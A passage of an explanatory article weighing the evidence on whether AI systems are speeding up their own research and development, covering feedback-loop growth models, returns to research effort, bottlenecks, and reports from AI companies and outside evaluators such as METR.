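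| Matthews and colleagues' walker | Machine | Machine | Machine, in simulation | People | People |
| MIT's jumping robot | People | Machine reshaped some parts | Machine, in simulation | People | People |

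## Checking whether machines speed up their own development

AlphaEvolve cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%, which saves about a day on a three-month training run. This is a feedback loop, since one AI system helped produce the next, but a very weak one. For machines to keep speeding up their own development, each improvement must speed up the work enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

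Some of the disagreement over whether machines have begun to speed up their own development is about definitions. As Whitfill and Cunningham explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), some people use the term "recursive self-improvement" whenever AI helps to improve AI. Others reserve it for growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without people. It is easier to test the narrower question of whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same. Whitfill and Cunningham call this self-sustaining acceleration.

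### Designers who run on computers

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff set out the simplest version of the argument in 1985. He assumed that computers double in speed every two years and that the engineers who achieve this are themselves programs running on those computers. After the first doubling the engineers work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Infinitely fast computers are impossible, so at least one of the assumptions must fail before then.

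Chip engineers use computers, but that alone does not show that this loop exists. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposed changing the engineers' computers and seeing how much progress changes. Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use machines from 1998, chips would double in about 19 months instead of 18, and that with machines from 2018 they would double in about 17. Computing speed was not what limited the engineers, and he supposed that Intel spent far more on salaries and factories than on computers.

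A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a 1998 computer. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old computers together, and that the bill would still be a small part of its budget. Neither had figures from Intel. The objection shows that chip design needs computers, but not that doubling their speed would double the speed of design.

Yudkowsky then imagined engineers who were software running on the chips they designed. Let *y* be the time the engineers have experienced and *t* the time on the calendar. If chip speed grows exponentially with the engineers' own time, then in suitable units

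d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, which gives *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

and *y* becomes infinite at the date *C*. Chips from six doublings ahead would hardly help human engineers, but they would make these engineers 64 times as fast. A ten-year halt in chip progress, measured in the engineers' time, would then last only eight weeks on the calendar.

He called the scenario unrealistic. It assumes that robots and factories speed up as much as the engineers do, and the economist Robin Hanson objected that it left out the usual parts of even the simplest growth models. But some AI research does now run on the chips, because AI agents that write code and run experiments are software.

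### How hard the next doubling is

Faster thinking doesn't guarantee faster progress if each discovery takes more thought than the last. Here, capability means the amount of research that machines can do in a month on a fixed set of chips, and *r* is the number of doublings in capability produced by each doubling of cumulative research.

To double capability once, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). The next doubling needs the same factor again but starts from a larger total, so it takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. If machines do all the research, however, they now work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

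2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. For *r* = 2, the work grows by a factor of 1.41 while the speed doubles, so each doubling takes 0.71 times as long. For *r* = 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. For *r* = 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much work and takes twice as long.

The table gives the length of each doubling in months if the first takes a year.

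| Doubling | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 2, but people keep a tenth of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 24 | 9.3 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 48 | 7.8 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 96 | 7.2 |
| Sixth | 2.1 | 12 | 384 | 8.7 |
| Eighth | 1.1 | 12 | 1,536 | 14.5 |

With *r* = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. With *r* = 0.5, the sixth doubling alone would take 32 years, even with machines doing all the research and getting better at it. Good's intelligence explosion therefore requires both a machine that can design a better one and an *r* above 1.

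When growth is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of capability divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the full paper behind the note, uses this to estimate *r* for AI software. It takes an estimate that algorithms became three times as efficient each year, meaning that reaching a given level of capability took a third as much training computing as the year before. Staff and experimental computing also roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1, which is the boundary.

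The evidence is too uncertain to establish whether *r* is above or below 1. Other estimates in the same paper put the yearly gain in efficiency between 1.5-fold and 10-fold, partly because they measure different things. If research effort tripled each year, those rates would imply an *r* between about 0.4 and 2.1. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought used a wider range in 2025, from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2.

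Chips look more promising by this measure. Transistor density doubled about every two years, a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year, while Bloom and colleagues found that research effort grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of about 5. If research were all that mattered, better chips would be a stronger basis for an explosion than better software.

### People, experiments and factories

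The pace of progress also depends on how much of the work still needs people. The last column of the table shows what happens if machines take over nine-tenths of the work and people do the rest no faster than before. By Amdahl's law, the pace can then rise at most tenfold. Doublings get shorter for about three years and then longer again, even though *r* is still 2. People's share might not stay at a tenth, and the outcome depends on whether it shrinks faster than the research gets harder.

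Cunningham and colleagues expect something similar, which they call a growth spurt, when AI is good at only some kinds of improvement. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's peak speed, agents can make it at most twice as fast. After that, progress depends on the parts of the system that agents can't improve.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to an apple-picking robot that can clear the low branches quickly but leaves the rest for people to pick. METR tested how far the agents of early 2026 could get in a public contest to train a small language model called NanoGPT as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and METR estimated that each further 1% took about 16 hours of human work, worth $2,500. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000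 to spend, started from an already highly optimised version and made only small improvements.

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into the final training of its models. Even if an agent writes the code for an experiment in five minutes, the experiment may still take a week to run. Agents might choose experiments better and so need fewer of them, but nobody has measured this well. Two members of Cunningham's group had earlier tried to estimate how far extra research labour can replace experimental computing, and their results were inconclusive. The *r* of about 1 comes from years in which staff and chips grew together. If only the number of agents grows, the return could be lower.

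Hardware has the longest delays. A chip plant takes about three years to build, so if new chips need a new kind of plant, even faster machine designers have to wait that long before they can run on those chips. Chip makers now shorten the wait between generations by building several plants at once, but a plant designed this year can't use ideas that the next generation of designers hasn't had yet.

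In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) defines the generation time as the time it takes to go round the loop once. He shows that capability can't rise towards infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If training a new model always takes three months, for example, the loop can go round only four times a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential if each new model were a bigger advance than the last, but it would not follow the curve that Solomonoff and Yudkowsky described.

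### What AI companies report about themselves

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the most figures on AI's part in its own research. Its *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared programs in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The amount of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

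Neither number measures research, because a researcher can decide everything about an experiment without typing any of the code. People also write more low-value code when code takes little effort to write, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise still implies that coding agents made individual researchers more than twice as productive. A company as a whole gains less if its researchers have to wait for chips.

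Anthropic published a more direct measure in September 2026. It estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, meaning that Claude did the work while people supervised, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings. The share can't keep growing at this rate, since fewer than two more doublings would take it to 100%, and the remaining work may be the hardest to hand over.

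The company has also compared Claude's judgement in AI research decisions with that of human researchers, in a test that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

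OpenAI's researchers do use the agents. A chart from the company, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's spending on them rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. By October it was $2,400 a day. In July the company reported that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This is good evidence that researchers find agents worth using, because the same chips could have run experiments. But these figures measure the resources that go into research, not how much research gets done.

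All of these figures come from companies that sell the agents.

### What outsiders found

Outside tests have given much weaker results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Repeating one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest that agents can run experiments well before they can produce research that experts accept.

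In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks that experienced open-source programmers had chosen, and found that AI made the programmers 19% slower. In METR's February 2026 update, programmers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the programmers and tasks that benefit most from AI were more likely to drop out of the experiment. Such trials become harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people are willing to work without it.

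Surveys avoid that problem but rely on people's guesses. Technical workers in METR's May 2026 survey thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast. Such guesses call for caution, because the programmers in the first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Anthropic also used a staff survey in a February 2026 risk report. METR reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also thought the report had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

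### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The most important outside evidence came in November 2026 from METR, which spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Chan and Huamani of the Associated Press report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range for the speedup as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

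METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", as quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* It was confident that faster growth in training computing was not the cause. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the rise, the pace without that extra help would have been about 1.2, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

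METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of the assessment. Its estimate covers only well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and agents may improve faster at those than at other work. METR also considered whether Anthropic had understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster.

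Anthropic's own estimates were not very different. Its public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a figure above 2 plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's testing, found no sustained doubling of the company's pace. According to Zvi, the estimate at that time was at least 1.5. After METR's report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details could help other companies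 go faster, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

A company can double its pace of progress without entering a self-sustaining acceleration. If agents made every researcher twice as productive and then stopped improving, progress would stay at twice the old pace. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the process to an epidemic, which grows only while each case causes more than one new case. Its "reproduction number" compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, so a steady trend doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration.

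### How strong the loop would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues tried to quantify this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale. In past data, each additional point on the index has corresponded to about 15% more training compute or 15% more efficient algorithms. If *r* is 1, making algorithms 15% more efficient takes about 15% more research effort, so the loop can sustain itself only if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

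Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If the loops were at the threshold for sustaining an acceleration, a 16-point gain would have made research about 12 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimate that their own productivity rose roughly fourfold, or 9% a point, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration but appear to be strengthening.

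In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam is more sceptical and estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger. Much of the difference could come from the survey figures. On a logarithmic scale, a fourfold gain over 16 points is a little over half of what the threshold requires. If the gain was only 1.4-fold to 2-fold, as in METR's survey, the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which is close to Naam's range.

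The threshold depends heavily on *r*. If *r* is 2, the threshold falls to about 8% a point, and Anthropic's fourfold gain would already be enough. If *r* is 0.5, it rises to about 31%. The calculation also averages over more than a year, and recent models may have helped research more per point than earlier ones did. The calculation is useful for organising the evidence, but its inputs are too uncertain to settle the question.

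Naam also argued in September that AI could automate only short pieces of research and that progress had not yet accelerated. METR's later findings weaken the claim about progress, because they include models that the public hadn't seen. Public data are harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which curves best predicted data not used to fit them, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. But it attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, when coding agents did very little AI research.

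### The forecasts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and called on AI companies to slow down. His co-founder Jack Clark had earlier put the chance that an AI system will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In *Import AI 455* (2026), Clark bases this estimate partly on time horizons, the length of the tasks that models can complete. Much of an AI researcher's day goes into jobs that take a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, and the best models can now complete many tasks of that length. The argument is strong for those jobs but weaker for research as a whole, because somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth launching.

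People outside Anthropic share the concern. More than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published a paper on the subject that month. It includes some tentative extrapolations in which AI could, by mid-2028, automate research projects that take months. The paper is good evidence that people at competing companies take the possibility seriously, but extrapolating task lengths doesn't show what *r* will be.

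The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve at AI research as it did at mathematics, where it went from unreliable arithmetic to major results within a few years. He argues that both fields reward enormous persistence in working through easy gains that people have missed. The comparison is fair for tasks such as making code run faster. It is weaker for finding new ways to train large models, because testing one can take thousands of chips for weeks, whereas a computer can check a formal proof with little computation.

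Economists have mostly asked what AI progress costs. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that progress has accelerated but that each step has cost more than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus argues in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog* that Anthropic has shown only faster coding under human control, and that general intelligence will need new ideas. His description fits the code figures well but doesn't explain METR's estimate of a faster pace.

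Earlier forecasts suggest that events have moved quickly. In August 2025, METR asked experts and forecasters with strong records how likely it was that growth in effective computing, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the forecasters. A little over a year later, METR estimated a doubling at one company, Anthropic, using a different measure.

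### Which observations would favour each side

Yudkowsky's thought experiment about Intel has become a practical test. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others a model from a year earlier, with the same chips and equally good staff, and compare their results after three months. If the newer model scored ten points higher on Epoch AI's index, the teams using it would need to make more than four times as much progress to meet the threshold for *r* = 1. A gain of 20% would suggest that the loop is still far too weak to meet it. Companies are unlikely to run a large test, since it would slow half their researchers, but even a small one would be better than a survey.

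If machines are speeding up their own development, the pace should also keep rising when other inputs don't. If Anthropic's pace doubled again while its staff and computing grew no faster than before, a one-off gain from coding agents would not explain it well. It would be further evidence if experts accepted agents' results without knowing whether a person or an agent had produced them, especially if the agents had chosen the questions.

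If sceptics are right, agents' gains will be concentrated in work that a computer can grade, and will shrink as the easy improvements run out. Claude's share of Anthropic's research could then climb well above 26% without the company's research speeding up to match. A chip shortage would be another test. If progress slowed in step with the supply of computing power while agents kept improving, computing power would be the limit, and better agents alone could not sustain an acceleration.
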